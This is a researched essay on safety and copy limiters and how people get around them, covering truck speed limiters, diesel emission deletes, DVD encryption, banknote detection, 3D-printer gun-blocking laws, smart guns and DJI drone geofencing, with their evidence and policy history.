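The American Trucking Associations, the main US trucking industry group, asked for a national speed limiter mandate in 2006. Schneider National and nine other trucking companies filed a separate petition. Ten years later, in September 2016, NHTSA and the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking companies, proposed requiring limiters on vehicles over 26,000 pounds and asked for comments on settings of 60, 65 and 68 mph. They estimated that a 65 mph limit would save 63 to 214 lives a year, as well as $848 million in fuel and emissions. FMCSA revived the idea in 2022, but the two agencies withdrew both the 2016 proposal and the 2022 follow-up in July 2025.

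Their main reason was uncertainty about safety. The estimate of lives saved counted only crashes that would become less severe at lower speeds. The agencies could not say how many crashes limiters would prevent or cause, such as when a car hits the back of a slower truck. They also expected automatic emergency braking to prevent some of the same crashes, although drivers sometimes switch assistance systems off.

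FMCSA and NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Federal Motor Carrier Safety Regulations* (2025) also raises objections about states' rights and cost. More than half the states allowed speeds above 68 mph on rural interstates, so a federal limiter would have overridden limits those states considered safe. Slower trucks cover less ground in a working day, so companies might have put more trucks on the road. The rule could also have reduced the profits of small owner-operators.

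Independent drivers made many of the same arguments. FMCSA received 15,638 comments on its 2022 notice, of which more than 15,000 included statements against the rule and about 300 gave it some support. Drivers said that lower speeds would cut their pay, because trucking companies have generally paid by the mile, and that longer days would make them more tired. Their most common concern about the 2016 proposal was the difference in speed between trucks and cars. OOIDA argued that traffic is safest when everyone travels at about the same speed.

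Ontario's figures on trucks struck from behind are only partial evidence against that last argument, because a truck limited to 105 km/h can slightly exceed the speed limit there. On a US interstate with a 75 mph limit, a truck held to 65 would be at least 10 mph slower than cars traveling at the limit. The agencies generally gave little weight to foreign evidence, arguing that drivers and trucks differ between countries.

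FleetOwner reported that the American Trucking Associations, which had asked for the rule, supported its withdrawal. Dan Horvath, the group's chief operating officer, said the withdrawal "was expected", according to TTNews' *FMCSA Abandons Speed Limiter Proposals for Heavy Trucks*. Large fleets probably lost little, since they could keep using their own limiters.

FMCSA and NHTSA similarly noted that operators who wanted limiters could still use them, but a mandate mostly affects operators who don't want them.

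### Diesel pickups without emission controls

Emission controls on diesel engines offer even less to the person who pays for them. Filters and catalysts remove soot and nitrogen oxides from the exhaust, which helps everyone who breathes the air nearby. The owner pays for maintenance and sometimes loses power or fuel economy. Like an airbag, a filter isn't a limiter, but many diesel trucks also have a limiter that protects the emission controls. These trucks need exhaust fluid to break down nitrogen oxides, and if it runs out, the engine computer cuts power.

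The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has the best evidence on how often owners remove these controls. EPA's *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020) covers large pickups, with loaded weights of 8,500 to 14,000 pounds. Investigators collected sales records for software that lets these trucks run without emission controls. Sellers generally locked each copy to one truck, so EPA could count each sale as one altered vehicle.

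EPA used this method to count 352,109 pickups that had lost their emission controls between 2009 and 2019, or 9% of the pickups of this size from model year 2003 or later. It then added an estimate for sales missing from distributors' records, which brought the total to 557,478, or about 15%. About half of the alterations happened when the truck was three years old or less.

EPA warned that this total was not an estimate of how common tampering is nationally. It could be too high, because the agency guessed what share of the market each distributor's records covered. It could also be too low, because EPA had no sales data for 12 of the 57 products it knew about and counted only trucks that had lost all their controls. According to a podcast transcript on EPA's website (EPA, 2023), "no one really knows" the true rate, but it could be as high as 40% of all diesel trucks.

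In tests, a pickup without emissions controls emitted 30 to 300 times as much nitrogen oxide as an unaltered one. EPA estimated that the altered trucks would emit an extra 570,000 tons of nitrogen oxide over their lifetimes, as much as adding more than 9 million pickups with working controls to the roads. A rule that 85% of owners obey can still lose most of its benefit when each violation does this much harm.

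The owners' motives were mostly practical. The EPA lists avoiding the cost and time of maintenance, getting more power or better fuel economy, and customizing the truck. *Justice Department Pulls Back on Criminal Prosecution of Diesel Emissions Deletes* (Roberts and Lockridge, 2026) also mentions the time commercial trucks spend out of service when their emissions systems need attention.

Owners did this illegally. The 1974 interlock rules had left car owners free to disconnect the device, but the Clean Air Act prohibits anyone from removing emission controls. In 2020 an individual faced a civil penalty of up to $4,819, and a manufacturer or dealer up to $48,192. EPA mostly pursued the companies that made and sold the products, resolving more than 70 cases involving over a million devices in the few years before the report. It left most enforcement against individual owners to the states.

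Federal enforcement has since become much weaker. In the fall of 2025 President Trump pardoned Troy Lake, whose company had disabled the monitoring systems on at least 344 commercial trucks. In January 2026 the Justice Department stopped bringing criminal charges for this kind of tampering, although civil penalties remain. In July Trump pardoned nine more people. One of the pardons involved a business that took in $4.3 million over two years by remotely disabling trucks' monitoring software for up to $4,500 a truck (Reichley, 2026, *Enforcement rollback, Trump pardons for diesel ‘defeat devices’ raise pollution concern*).

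Also in July 2026, EPA proposed to end the requirement for the limiter itself, which cuts engine power when the exhaust fluid runs out. Wolfe (2026), in the trade press report *EPA finally unveils relaxed NOx rule*, calls the power loss "troublesome". NRDC, an environmental group, and seven other organizations oppose the change because they expect more drivers to run without fluid. Their *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026) estimate that if 2% of heavy vehicles did so, the extra pollution would cause 16,200 to 37,300 premature deaths between 2027 and 2055. Nobody knows what share of drivers would run without fluid.

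### Bypassed guards on factory machines

Unlike removing a diesel filter, which mostly harms other people, defeating a machine's safety guard mostly endangers the operator, yet it is common too. Many machines have a guard door with a switch that stops the machine when the door opens, much like the seat belt interlock. A survey published in 2006 by the federation of German industrial accident insurers (HVBG) estimated that workplaces bypassed about 37% of the protective devices on metalworking machines, permanently or some of the time. The survey relied on reports from people in the industry, so the figure is less certain than a count from inspections would be.

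The reasons resembled those that drivers gave for bypassing the interlock. Guards made work slower and less convenient, especially when a worker had to set up a machine or clear a fault, because he often needed to see or reach the moving parts the guard kept him away from. Bypassing the guard saved him time on every job, while an injury was unlikely on any one of them. His employer also gained from faster production, which gave a supervisor some reason to ignore the problem.

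Better guards can remove some of these reasons. For example, a setup mode can let a machine run slowly with the door open while the worker holds down a switch. Under ISO 14119, the international standard on guard interlocks, designers should now consider why someone might want to bypass a guard and reduce that motive, as well as making the guard harder to bypass.

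## Limits on copying music, films and banknotes, 1992 to 2026

Disconnecting the 1974 interlock or altering a truck's speed limiter affects only one vehicle. Limits on copying music and films failed differently, because one person could find a way past them and share it with everyone else. Limits on copying banknotes date from about the same time, and copiers and image editors still have them.

### The copy flag in digital recorders

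Anyone who taped a friend's record in 1980 got a slightly worse copy, and a copy of that copy sounded even worse. Digital audio tape (DAT), which reached the market in 1987, removed this limit because every copy could be as good as the original. Record companies first asked Congress to require recorders to contain a chip called Copycode. The companies would cut a narrow band of frequencies out of their recordings, and the chip would stop a recorder from taping anything that lacked the band. The National Bureau of Standards tested Copycode and reported in 1988 that it audibly damaged some music, sometimes failed, and was easy to bypass.

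The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 adopted a milder limiter, the Serial Copy Management System, which reads a flag in the digital signal. A recorder with this system can copy a commercial disc any number of times, but it marks each copy, and other recorders with the system will not copy anything with that mark. Under the bargain in the act, manufacturers paid the music industry 2% of the price of each recorder and 3% of the price of blank media, and consumers got protection from lawsuits over noncommercial home recording.

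Few households bought DAT recorders. By the late 1990s people were copying music on computers, which the act did not cover. The record industry sued the maker of the Rio, an early portable MP3 player, for leaving out the copy system. A federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that the Rio didn't need the system because it copied files from a computer's hard drive. The law still requires the system, but in a kind of recorder that hardly anyone buys. People didn't have to tamper with it, because products without it were better for copying music.

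### DVD encryption and the class break

Manufacturers could build recorders that ignored a copy-control flag, so film studios wanted stronger protection before they released films on DVD. They encrypted the discs with the Content Scramble System. A player needs a secret key to unscramble the film, and manufacturers could get a key only by signing a license that also obliged them to enforce other limits, such as region locks. The studios could therefore impose conditions on every legitimate manufacturer without a law requiring the encryption.

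In October 1999 a program called DeCSS appeared online that let anyone unscramble almost any DVD. Jon Lech Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, had produced it with two people he knew only through the internet. The key in one licensed software player was not hidden well enough, and the encryption itself was weak.

This was a class break. Finding the flaw took skill, but people needed very little to use the program, which worked on discs from any studio. The designers had planned for a leaked key by making it possible to produce future discs that the key would not open. But the key still opened the discs already in people's homes, and researchers soon found other keys because the encryption was weak. The studios couldn't replace the system without making existing players useless. An altered open-weight AI model spreads in much the same way, since one person does the work and others download the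 result.

Films are also hard to protect because most people who want a free copy never need the program. One person unscrambles the disc and shares the file. Biddle, England and fellow Microsoft engineers argued in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (2002) that such sharing would defeat copy protection on anything popular, because a few skilled users could supply everyone else. They concluded that legal sellers would have to compete on convenience and price.

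The studios could also sue under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which prohibits breaking a lock that controls access to a copyrighted work and distributing tools for doing so. They sued the hacker magazine *2600*, which had posted DeCSS, and won in 2000 and again on appeal in 2001. Norwegian courts acquitted Johansen twice in 2003. Copies of the program stayed online throughout these cases.

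The law worked better against companies. 321 Studios, which sold DVD-copying software in ordinary shops, lost in court and closed in 2004. In 2009 a judge stopped RealNetworks from selling a similar product. Americans could still find free software for copying DVDs, but they could not buy a well-supported product from an identifiable company. That probably deterred some casual users, though nobody has measured how many.

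Some of the people it deterred had lawful purposes. A film professor who wanted to show clips in class could be breaking the law by unscrambling a disc the college owned. The Librarian of Congress, who can grant exemptions every three years, granted one for film professors in 2006. The exemption let them break the encryption but didn't allow anyone to sell them a tool to do so.

US spending on DVDs kept rising until the mid-2000s, even though determined copiers had been able to defeat the encryption since 1999. Sales might have been higher if the encryption had held, but most customers evidently kept paying.

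### Why music sellers gave up copy protection

Record companies had sold unprotected CDs since the 1980s, so a protected download restricted its buyer and almost nobody else. Songs from Apple's iTunes Store, which opened in 2003, played on a limited number of computers and on no portable player except Apple's iPod. Apple's chief executive, Steve Jobs, wrote in his February 2007 open letter *Thoughts on Music* that online stores sold fewer than 2 billion protected songs in 2006, while record companies sold more than 20 billion unprotected songs on CD.

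Attempts to prevent the copying of CDs went badly. In 2005 a security researcher found that some Sony BMG discs installed hidden software on customers' computers, and that other people could use this software to conceal malicious programs. Sony BMG recalled the discs and faced several lawsuits.

Apple's copy protection also gave it power over the record companies. Because Apple did not license the protection to rivals, customers with large iTunes collections had a strong reason to keep buying iPods, and the record companies could not easily do without Apple's store. They could help Apple's competitors by selling unprotected files. EMI began selling them in 2007, and by early 2008 all four major companies were selling unprotected songs through Amazon. In January 2009, Apple announced that it would remove protection from its whole music catalog within about three months.

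The companies dropped protection at different times, which let Laurina Zhang (2018) estimate its effect on sales in *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail*. Removing it raised digital sales by about 10% on average, with a gain of about 30% for less popular albums and no measurable gain for top sellers. One possible reason is that sharing helped people discover obscure music. The market was already full of unprotected copies, so the result doesn't show that a limiter would lose money where no such copies exist.

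Copy protection later came back with streaming services, which encrypt songs and films. Subscribers seem to mind it much less, perhaps because they pay for access to a catalog and do not think of the songs as their own.

### How copiers and software recognize banknotes

In 2002 Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, worked out why a color copier would not copy euro notes. The notes carry many small circles, and the copier detected a particular arrangement of five. Kuhn named this pattern the EURion constellation because it resembles Orion. Designers often disguise it. On one British £20 note the circles were the heads of musical notes, and on the US $20 bill they are the zeros in tiny yellow 20s scattered across the bill.

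Home computers needed a different approach, because a scanner, an image editor and a printer might come from three companies. According to the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group (CBCDG), the governors of the G10 central banks authorized work in May 2000 on what became the Counterfeit Deterrence System. The system prevents computers and imaging tools from capturing or reproducing a protected note. "Several leading" hardware and software makers adopted it voluntarily. Central Banking's *Central Banks close the net on counterfeiters* describes the systems as secret and aimed at amateur counterfeiting.

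The central banks have never published how the system works. Steven Murdoch, also at Cambridge, tested the version in the image editor Adobe Photoshop in 2004 and found that it did not depend on the circles. It most likely detects a digital watermark, a faint pattern added to the note's artwork that software can find even in part of an image.

Photoshop was also where users first noticed the system. Adobe added it in 2003 without telling customers, and by January 2004 they were complaining that the program would not open pictures of money. Many had lawful reasons to open them. US rules allow color pictures of banknotes in advertisements and books if they are one-sided and clearly larger or smaller than real notes, but the software had no way to detect the intended print size. Others objected to a company putting secret code from central banks into a program they had paid hundreds of dollars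 for.

CBCDG's *Frequently Asked Questions* tells consumers that they "will not notice any difference" in how products with the system perform. That is true for most people, but not for a designer working with a picture of a $20 bill. The central banks supply approved images for lawful reproduction, so a blocked designer can still get one by requesting it.

### Why the banknote limiter lasted

Having few suppliers helped the banknote limits succeed, but it can't be the whole explanation. A small number of companies make most of the world's copiers, printers and professional image editors, so the central banks could approach them one by one. But the limiters on DVDs and music failed, even though all DVD players depended on licenses from one organization and four companies controlled most recorded music. According to the FAQ of CBCDG, which now has 36 member institutions, some countries were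 considering legislation, procurement preferences or import restrictions, so manufacturers may also have volunteered to avoid a mandate.

The lack of lawful demand seems to matter more. Hardly anyone needs to copy a banknote, whereas almost everyone who bought a song in 2005 wanted to play it on more than one device. False blocks on banknote images are therefore rare and affect a small group of designers, teachers and collectors. A rival image editor gains few customers by advertising that it can open these images. Some free editors never adopted the system, with no visible harm to Adobe.

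The note's other defenses also matter because they let the limiter fail without much damage. Someone who prints a $20 bill still has to fool a cashier, whereas a decrypted film is as good as the original. Anderson and Williams (2007), in *Currency Design in the United States and Abroad*, list features that an office printer can't reproduce properly, including raised ink, watermarks, color-shifting ink and threads that glow under ultraviolet light. They cite a National Research Council committee that thought no single feature could stop even a casual counterfeiter, since a determined one can simulate nearly any of them. The committee recommended combining several features with aggressive law enforcement. Counterfeiters range from people with an inkjet printer to governments with their own banknote presses, and the copying limiter is useless against those governments.

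A limiter can last without achieving much, and the evidence on what this one has achieved is thin. The European Central Bank (ECB) withdrew about 554,000 counterfeit euro notes in 2024, or 18 for every million genuine notes in circulation. That is low, but the annual totals have moved in both directions since the Counterfeit Deterrence System came into use:

| Year | Counterfeit euro notes withdrawn |
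|---|---|
| 2003 | 551,000 |
| 2009 | 860,000 |
| 2015 | 899,000 |
| 2021 | 347,000 |
| 2024 | 554,000 |

The limiter was present in all these years, so it cannot explain the swings. New note designs, police raids on large print shops and the decline of cash during the pandemic are more plausible causes. The number of genuine notes also grew a great deal, so counterfeits per genuine note fell by more than the total did.

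US figures are more discouraging. The Secret Service told Bloomberg in 2014 that inkjet or laser printers had produced nearly 60% of the counterfeit money recovered in the country the year before, up from less than 1% in 1995. Home printers had improved greatly in between, so the share might have been higher without the limiter. Even so, a decade after manufacturers adopted it, printing money at home was the most common method of counterfeiting. Nobody seems to have published a study that isolates the limiter's effect, which would be difficult because central banks redesigned their notes in the same years and no large country went without the system.

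The limiter probably stops some people who would otherwise have photocopied banknotes on impulse. Since it doesn't inconvenience most users, even a small effect could justify it.

### Tracking dots

Many color laser printers also print a grid of tiny, almost invisible yellow dots on every page. In 2005 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, decoded the dots from one line of Xerox printers and found that they recorded the printer's serial number and the date and time of printing. An investigator with a counterfeit note could ask the manufacturer who had bought the printer.

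The dots do not stop anyone from printing, so they aren't a limiter and cause no false blocks. Users also see no sign of them, which may be why the dots drew few complaints for years. But they affect every user, including people with good reasons to be anonymous. When The Intercept published a leaked US intelligence report in 2017, readers found the dots in the scanned pages and decoded the time of printing. The government had apparently identified the leaker, Reality Winner, by checking who had printed the document, but the dots could have helped.

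The Counterfeit Deterrence System, by contrast, blocks the job, and CBCDG says the system cannot track anyone's use of a computer. A designer loses some freedom to work with pictures of money but keeps her privacy. Blocking, when it works, also prevents the harm, whereas tracking only works if someone investigates later.

### The state laws on 3D-printed guns

Two US states now want 3D printers to block the printing of gun parts, much as copiers block the copying of banknotes. A 3D printer builds objects from a digital design, usually in plastic. People have used them to make gun frames, as well as parts that convert a semiautomatic pistol into a machine gun. Because the frame normally carries the serial number, a gun with a printed frame is hard to trace.

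New York's governor signed the first law on May 27, 2026. Under the New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026), a printer must not start a job until a detection algorithm has checked the file and found that it would not produce a gun or an illegal gun part. The law also counts computer-controlled machines that cut shapes out of solid material as printers. A working group has a year from its first meeting to recommend standards, and the state then has nine months to issue rules. The ban on selling printers without blocking starts a year after that, with an exception for licensed gunsmiths, according to the New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026). Fabbaloo's *New York’s New 3D Printing Legislation Raises Questions About Feasibility* (2026) puts the likely date at about 2029. If the working group decides that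 blocking is not technologically feasible, the state will not issue the rules until the group finds that it is.

California's law, AB 2047, followed on September 26. Its mandate depends on whether ASTM International, a private standards organization, publishes a standard for blocking technology. According to CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026), which summarizes the final version, the state Department of Justice must check for a standard every quarter, starting by July 2027. If it finds one, it has two years to issue performance standards that printers on sale will have to meet. If there is no standard by July 2029, the department can stop checking, and the mandate may never take effect. Printer makers can help write ASTM standards, so they may have some influence over whether this one appears.

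Earlier drafts were stricter. The June version set fixed dates, including a sales ban from December 2029, and made it a misdemeanor to disable the blocking technology in order to make guns. The summary of the final law includes neither the dates nor the misdemeanor. Existing machines are exempt, as Morales (2026) notes in *California bill requiring 3D printers to block firearm printing becomes law*. Washington and Colorado have considered similar bills. As of December 2026, no state yet requires printers on sale to block anything.

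#### Can software recognize a gun part?

Central banks can put a pattern in every banknote for copiers to recognize, and a counterfeiter who leaves it out makes a less convincing note. Gun parts carry no such mark, and a part with an unusual shape can work just as well as a standard one. Software meant to block gun parts therefore has to infer an object's purpose from its shape.

The way 3D printers work adds to the difficulty. A program called a slicer cuts the design into thin layers and converts them into a long list of movements. The printer follows this list but has no representation of the finished object. In an example from EFF, a simple rectangular part took 173,490 lines of instructions. EFF argues that the small computers inside many printers couldn't reconstruct the shape from such a list. Manufacturers would have to send every job to an online checking service or lock the printer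 to one approved slicer.

Companies have offered detection of 3D-printed gun parts for over a decade. Fox News' *New firearm component detection algorithm prevents 3D gun printing* (2015) describes a product from a Danish firm. But there has been little evidence that such products work. Several bills relied on one that All3DP, a 3D-printing publication, could trace only to a 2024 press release.

The best evidence that detection can work is Columbia University's *An Adversarial Benchmark for Firearm Detection in 3D Printing*. Its most accurate method, which compares geometric features, missed 2 of about 4,000 firearm devices and raised no false alarms on 1,000 harmless models. All three main detectors remained at least about 99% accurate against attempts to disguise the files. A check took at most about an eighth of a second. The method that the paper labels the industry status quo did no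 better than chance.

These results undercut the claim, common among opponents, that software cannot tell a gun part from anything else. They are weaker evidence about false blocks in everyday use. Zero errors in 1,000 tests is consistent with an actual false-block rate as high as 0.3%. If one print job in 10,000 were a gun part, that rate would mean about 30 harmless jobs blocked for each gun part. The actual rate could be far lower, but only a much larger test could show it. The choice of harmless models also matters, because toy guns, film props and pipe fittings are harder to tell from gun parts than vases are. In *California’s new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology*, Udinmwen (2026) raises the same concern about ordinary machine parts.

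Even a perfect detector would work only if users could not bypass it. The Columbia methods check a design when someone uploads or slices it, so a user can avoid the check if the printer accepts instructions from any slicer. Many hobbyists therefore care less about the detection method than about the prospect of a locked printer. EFF expects manufacturers to use such locks to sell their own materials, and to leave owners stranded when they stop supporting the software. Fabbaloo fears that small manufacturers and open-source designs would disappear from the market because complying would cost too much.

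#### The dispute over whether blocking would reduce crime

Supporters say 3D-printed guns are a fast-growing problem. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) quotes the bill's author, who cites a report by the gun control group Everytown that recoveries of these guns rose 1,000% between 2020 and 2024. The percentage is hard to interpret without the starting number, which was probably small. ABC News' *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (2026) gives federal figures for privately made guns that police recovered in crimes and submitted to federal authorities, which rose from about 1,600 in 2017 to nearly 27,500 in 2023. These figures do not separate printed guns from those made with other kits and tools.

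The better argument for the laws is that they might deter amateurs. Everytown's *LEADING THE WAY* (2026) lists recent cases, including an 18-year-old in San Jose who had 27 finished or nearly finished guns in his bedroom. Much like the amateur counterfeiter at the office copier, a teenager with a shop-bought printer and a downloaded file might give up if he meets an obstacle. Barros Farrar, in *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*, writes that supporters are betting mainly on this friction.

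Opponents answer that the obstacle will not last. EFF expects skilled designers to produce altered files that pass the check, and anyone able to print a gun today could then follow their instructions. That would be a class break, although the maker could respond with an update, whereas the DVD studios could not update discs. Schneier (2026), in *3D Printer Surveillance*, calls blocking "the same problem as DRM" (digital copy protection) because both try to stop a general-purpose computer from doing specific things. The California Rifle & Pistol Association adds that criminals can buy printers in another state. Even Bill Decker of the Association of 3D Printing, which supports both states' legislation, told the Associated Press that "it's not going to work".

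Some of these objections are too broad, because they would equally rule out banknote detection, which also runs on general-purpose computers and has survived for two decades even though some software lacks it. It has survived partly because a forger who gets past it still has to produce a convincing note. Someone who prints a gun frame faces no equivalent second test, but usually needs metal parts from elsewhere, which the law could also restrict.

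Opponents also object on constitutional grounds. The committee's staff thought the bill was unlikely to violate the right to bear arms, because it regulates the sale of machines, not guns. They were less sure about free speech, because courts disagree on when computer code counts as speech and California had not previously required a limiter on machines with so many other uses.

Prosecutors are meanwhile trying the central banks' method of persuading a few large companies. Fabbaloo's *US Prosecutors Call on Bambu Lab, Creality, and Flashforge* (2026) reports on a July letter in which prosecutors asked the three manufacturers to put blocking technology in every printer they sell in the United States. Three companies are few enough to persuade, but a printer maker that locked its machines to one slicer would affect every customer on every job, whereas Adobe could add banknote detection without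 changing how most customers worked.

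## Limits that makers chose themselves: car speed caps, smart guns and drone geofencing, 1987 to 2026

Adobe and the copier makers adopted banknote detection though no law required it, and they have kept it for more than twenty years. Other companies have limited their own products with mixed results. A company that does this alone may lose customers to rivals, and it can also remove the limit later.

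### Speed caps on German cars and Volvos

German carmakers began limiting their fastest cars to 250 km/h (155 mph) in 1987, starting with a BMW sedan. The Verge describes a "gentleman's agreement" among Mercedes-Benz, Audi and BMW to reduce deaths on the autobahn, the German motorway network, parts of which have no speed limit. The companies also had a commercial motive, because environmental campaigners wanted a general speed limit, which would have made fast cars less attractive.

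The cap barely affected buyers, since few cars of the time could exceed 250 km/h and traffic rarely allows it. Buyers who objected could have the limiter removed before collecting the car, according to Carlist.my's *'180kmh' Is Volvo's Magic Number. But Why Bother?* BMW and Mercedes now sell an option that raises the limit to around 300 km/h on some models. The 250 km/h cap remains the default, but it mainly restrains buyers who didn't care enough to pay for a higher one.

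Volvo's cap is stricter. Since 2020 its new cars have had a top speed of 180 km/h (112 mph), and owners cannot have the limit lifted. Volvo builds police and rescue vehicles without it. The Verge reported that the cap would not apply to Polestar, Volvo's electric performance brand. Volvo seems to have considered a lower figure but thought 180 km/h best balanced safety and buyers' attitudes, according to *All Volvo cars now limited to 180km/h*. When it announced the cap, Volvo said it was willing to lose potential customers over it.

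German buyers had the most to lose from Volvo's 180 km/h cap, because they could legally drive faster. In July 2020 Volvo's German subsidiary invited twelve journalists to compare capped cars with otherwise identical ones that could reach 220 km/h. They drove 458 km in ordinary weekday traffic, nearly all of it on the autobahn. Volvo Car Germany's *Absicherung auf 180 km/h Höchstgeschwindigkeit ist „ausschließlich emotionale Diskussion“* (2020) reports that the faster cars arrived four minutes earlier on average, although two pairs of drivers arrived at the same time. The faster cars also used 5.22 liters more diesel, which cost nearly €6 at the time.

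Volvo ran this test to defend its own policy and conceded that the test was not representative. The limiter would make a bigger difference on an empty road at night, since 100 km takes 33 minutes at 180 km/h and 27 minutes at 220. But the average speed in both groups was about 120 km/h, so traffic slowed the journalists much more than the limiter did.

Volvo sold 705,452 cars in 2019, the last full year before its speed cap, and a record 763,389 in 2024, according to Volvo Cars' *Der neue Volvo EX60*. The company also introduced new electric models in those years, so sales might have grown more without the cap, but the figures rule out a mass rejection by buyers. An undated Volvo support page, *Performance*, lists 180 km/h as a top speed.

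The benefit of Volvo's 180 km/h cap is probably small too. Driving faster than that is illegal almost everywhere outside Germany, and most deaths from speeding happen at much lower speeds. Volvo presented the cap partly as a way to make people think about speeding. The cap came with the Care Key, which lets an owner set a lower limit before lending the car to a teenager, for example. The Care Key is likely to matter more to most families, because it lets the owner choose a limit for someone else's driving.

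### Smart guns and the fear of a mandate

Smith & Wesson, then the largest US handgun maker, fared much worse. In March 2000 it signed an agreement with the Clinton administration, partly to escape lawsuits that cities had brought or threatened against gun makers. It promised to fit locks to its guns and to spend 2% of its gun revenue developing smart guns, which fire only for a recognized user. It also agreed to include the technology in new designs within three years.

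Gun owners boycotted the company, encouraged by the National Rifle Association (NRA), the main gun owners' lobby. Sales fell so far that Smith & Wesson halted production for several weeks that summer. Its British parent had paid about $112 million for it in 1987 and sold it in 2001 for $15 million to a buyer that also took on its debts. No other large gun maker signed the agreement, and the Bush administration did not enforce it.

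The boycott is weak evidence of whether people wanted smart guns, which were a small part of the deal. The agreement also imposed a code of conduct on any dealer who wanted to keep selling Smith & Wesson guns, and parts of that code covered other brands. Many owners objected to a gun maker negotiating at all with a government that favored gun control.

A New Jersey law of December 2002 would have required dealers in the state to stop selling ordinary handguns about three years after a smart gun went on sale anywhere in the United States. Police guns were exempt. Supporters hoped that a guaranteed market would encourage companies to develop the technology, but the law also gave everyone who opposed the restriction a reason to prevent the first sale of a smart gun.

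In 2014 the German company Armatix tried to sell the iP1, a .22 caliber pistol that worked only near a special radio watch. Newspapers reported that a California shooting range was selling it, and after an angry campaign the range denied any connection with the gun. Andy Raymond, a dealer in Maryland, announced he would stock it, received death threats and quickly backed down. Raymond opposed the New Jersey mandate but thought people who wanted a smart gun should be free to buy one.

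Selling the iP1 would not have triggered the mandate the protesters feared. That November, New Jersey's acting attorney general concluded that the gun didn't meet the law's definition of a smart gun, because anyone could fire it while the watch was within ten inches.

Ordinary buyers had the more practical worry that a smart gun might not fire when they needed it. A false block on a printer wastes a few minutes, but on a gun kept for self-defense it could be fatal. The exemption for police is unlikely to have reassured them. The iP1 could also fail to block an unauthorized user. In 2017 a hacker who called himself Plore showed that he could fire it without the watch by holding about $15 worth of magnets against it, which was a class break, meaning that the same method would work on other guns of that model.

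A survey of US gun owners published by Johns Hopkins University researchers in 2019 helps to separate the two objections. It found that 79% thought dealers should sell smart guns alongside ordinary ones, but only 5% were very likely to buy one if it cost an extra $300. Without the New Jersey law, smart guns would probably still have sold slowly, but dealers could have stocked them without being threatened, and manufacturers could have learned from the first customers how often the guns failed.

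In 2019, New Jersey replaced its mandate with a law that lets dealers keep selling ordinary handguns but requires them to offer at least one smart gun once a state commission has approved a model. Biofire, a Colorado company, began taking orders in 2023 for a $1,499 pistol that unlocks by fingerprint or face recognition, and has since delivered some to customers. Smart guns remain a tiny share of the roughly 15 million guns Americans buy each year.

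### How DJI kept drones out of restricted airspace

Drone geofencing reached far more people than smart guns did, mainly because one company, the Chinese manufacturer DJI, sold most of the drones. DJI makes 70% to 80% of the drones operating in the United States, according to Commercial UAV News' *Dedrone’s Mary Lou Smulders discusses the impact of DJI’s geofencing decision*.

A DJI drone finds its position by satellite. Under the geofencing system, its software compared that position with a map of sensitive places such as airports, prisons and power plants. What happened next depended on the type of zone:

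- In a warning zone, the pilot saw an alert on the app and could carry on.
- In an authorization zone, the drone stayed locked until the pilot confirmed in the app that he had permission to fly. He needed a DJI account verified with a phone number or credit card.
- In a restricted zone, such as the area around a major airport, the pilot had to apply to DJI and wait for its staff to review the request.

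A DJI drone inside a restricted zone would not take off. If it reached the edge of a zone in flight, it slowed down and hovered. If it got inside, it landed automatically, and the pilot could steer it sideways but not stop the descent. Hunterbrook Media's *China’s DJI, World’s Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* takes these details from DJI's description. The system combined a soft limiter for minor risks with a hard one for major risks, and DJI's staff decided who was exempt from the hard one.

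DJI launched geofencing in 2013, when small drones were new and few rules covered them. The company says its purpose was to promote responsible flying and to stop pilots from entering restricted airspace by accident (DJI, 2025). In January 2015 one of its drones crashed on the White House grounds, and the company responded by blocking flights across the Washington area.

In August 2015 drones flew close to airliners at New York's John F. Kennedy Airport on three consecutive days, and Senator Chuck Schumer introduced a bill to require geofencing in every drone sold in the country. The bill stalled. That November DJI added temporary restrictions to its map, such as those over forest fires and stadiums. *Why Your Drone Can’t Fly Near Airports Anymore* (Leswing, 2015) quotes a lawyer who thought the industry might be trying to "hold off on draconian legislation". The German carmakers probably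 had a similar motive for capping their cars' speed.

DJI's geofence did not cover a new temporary restriction unless the drone connected to the internet before takeoff. By 2017 a Russian company, Coptersafe, was selling software that removed the no-fly zones from DJI drones. DJI issued updates to block such changes, but pilots could refuse to install them. The share of pilots who got around the geofence was probably small, since most never needed to enter a restricted zone, but nobody seems to have published an estimate.

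### Why DJI removed the geofence

In January 2024, DJI began replacing its no-fly zones with warnings in the United Kingdom and several EU countries, including Belgium, France and Germany. The change reached Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg in June, and the remaining EU countries in January 2025. It took effect in the United States on January 13, 2025. After a pilot accepts the update, the app marks the old restricted zones as "Enhanced Warning Zones" and shows an alert, but no longer stops the drone from entering them.

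DJI explained its decision in a later post, arguing that operators should have control of their drones because regulators hold them responsible for their flights. No regulator had required geofencing in the decade since DJI introduced it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airspace, confirmed to Hunterbrook Media that it does not require manufacturers to include geofencing. DJI's map also followed an international standard for the airspace around airports and did not always match the FAA's map, so pilots could get conflicting information about where they were allowed to fly.

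DJI's best argument was that the old arrangement could delay pilots who already had permission to fly. An automated FAA system can often approve a flight near an airport instantly, but DJI noted that the pilot might still have had to apply to the company and wait for a manual review. Some of these pilots worked for police and fire departments and needed to launch in an emergency.

Data from Florida suggest that such false blocks could have been common. The FAA-sponsored *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (Wallace, Rice, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared flights detected by receivers near three small and medium-sized airports with the FAA's automated approvals. Near Daytona Beach, 179 of 335 flights in the controlled area (53%) matched an approval, so a geofence that blocked all 335 would have been wrong more than half the time.

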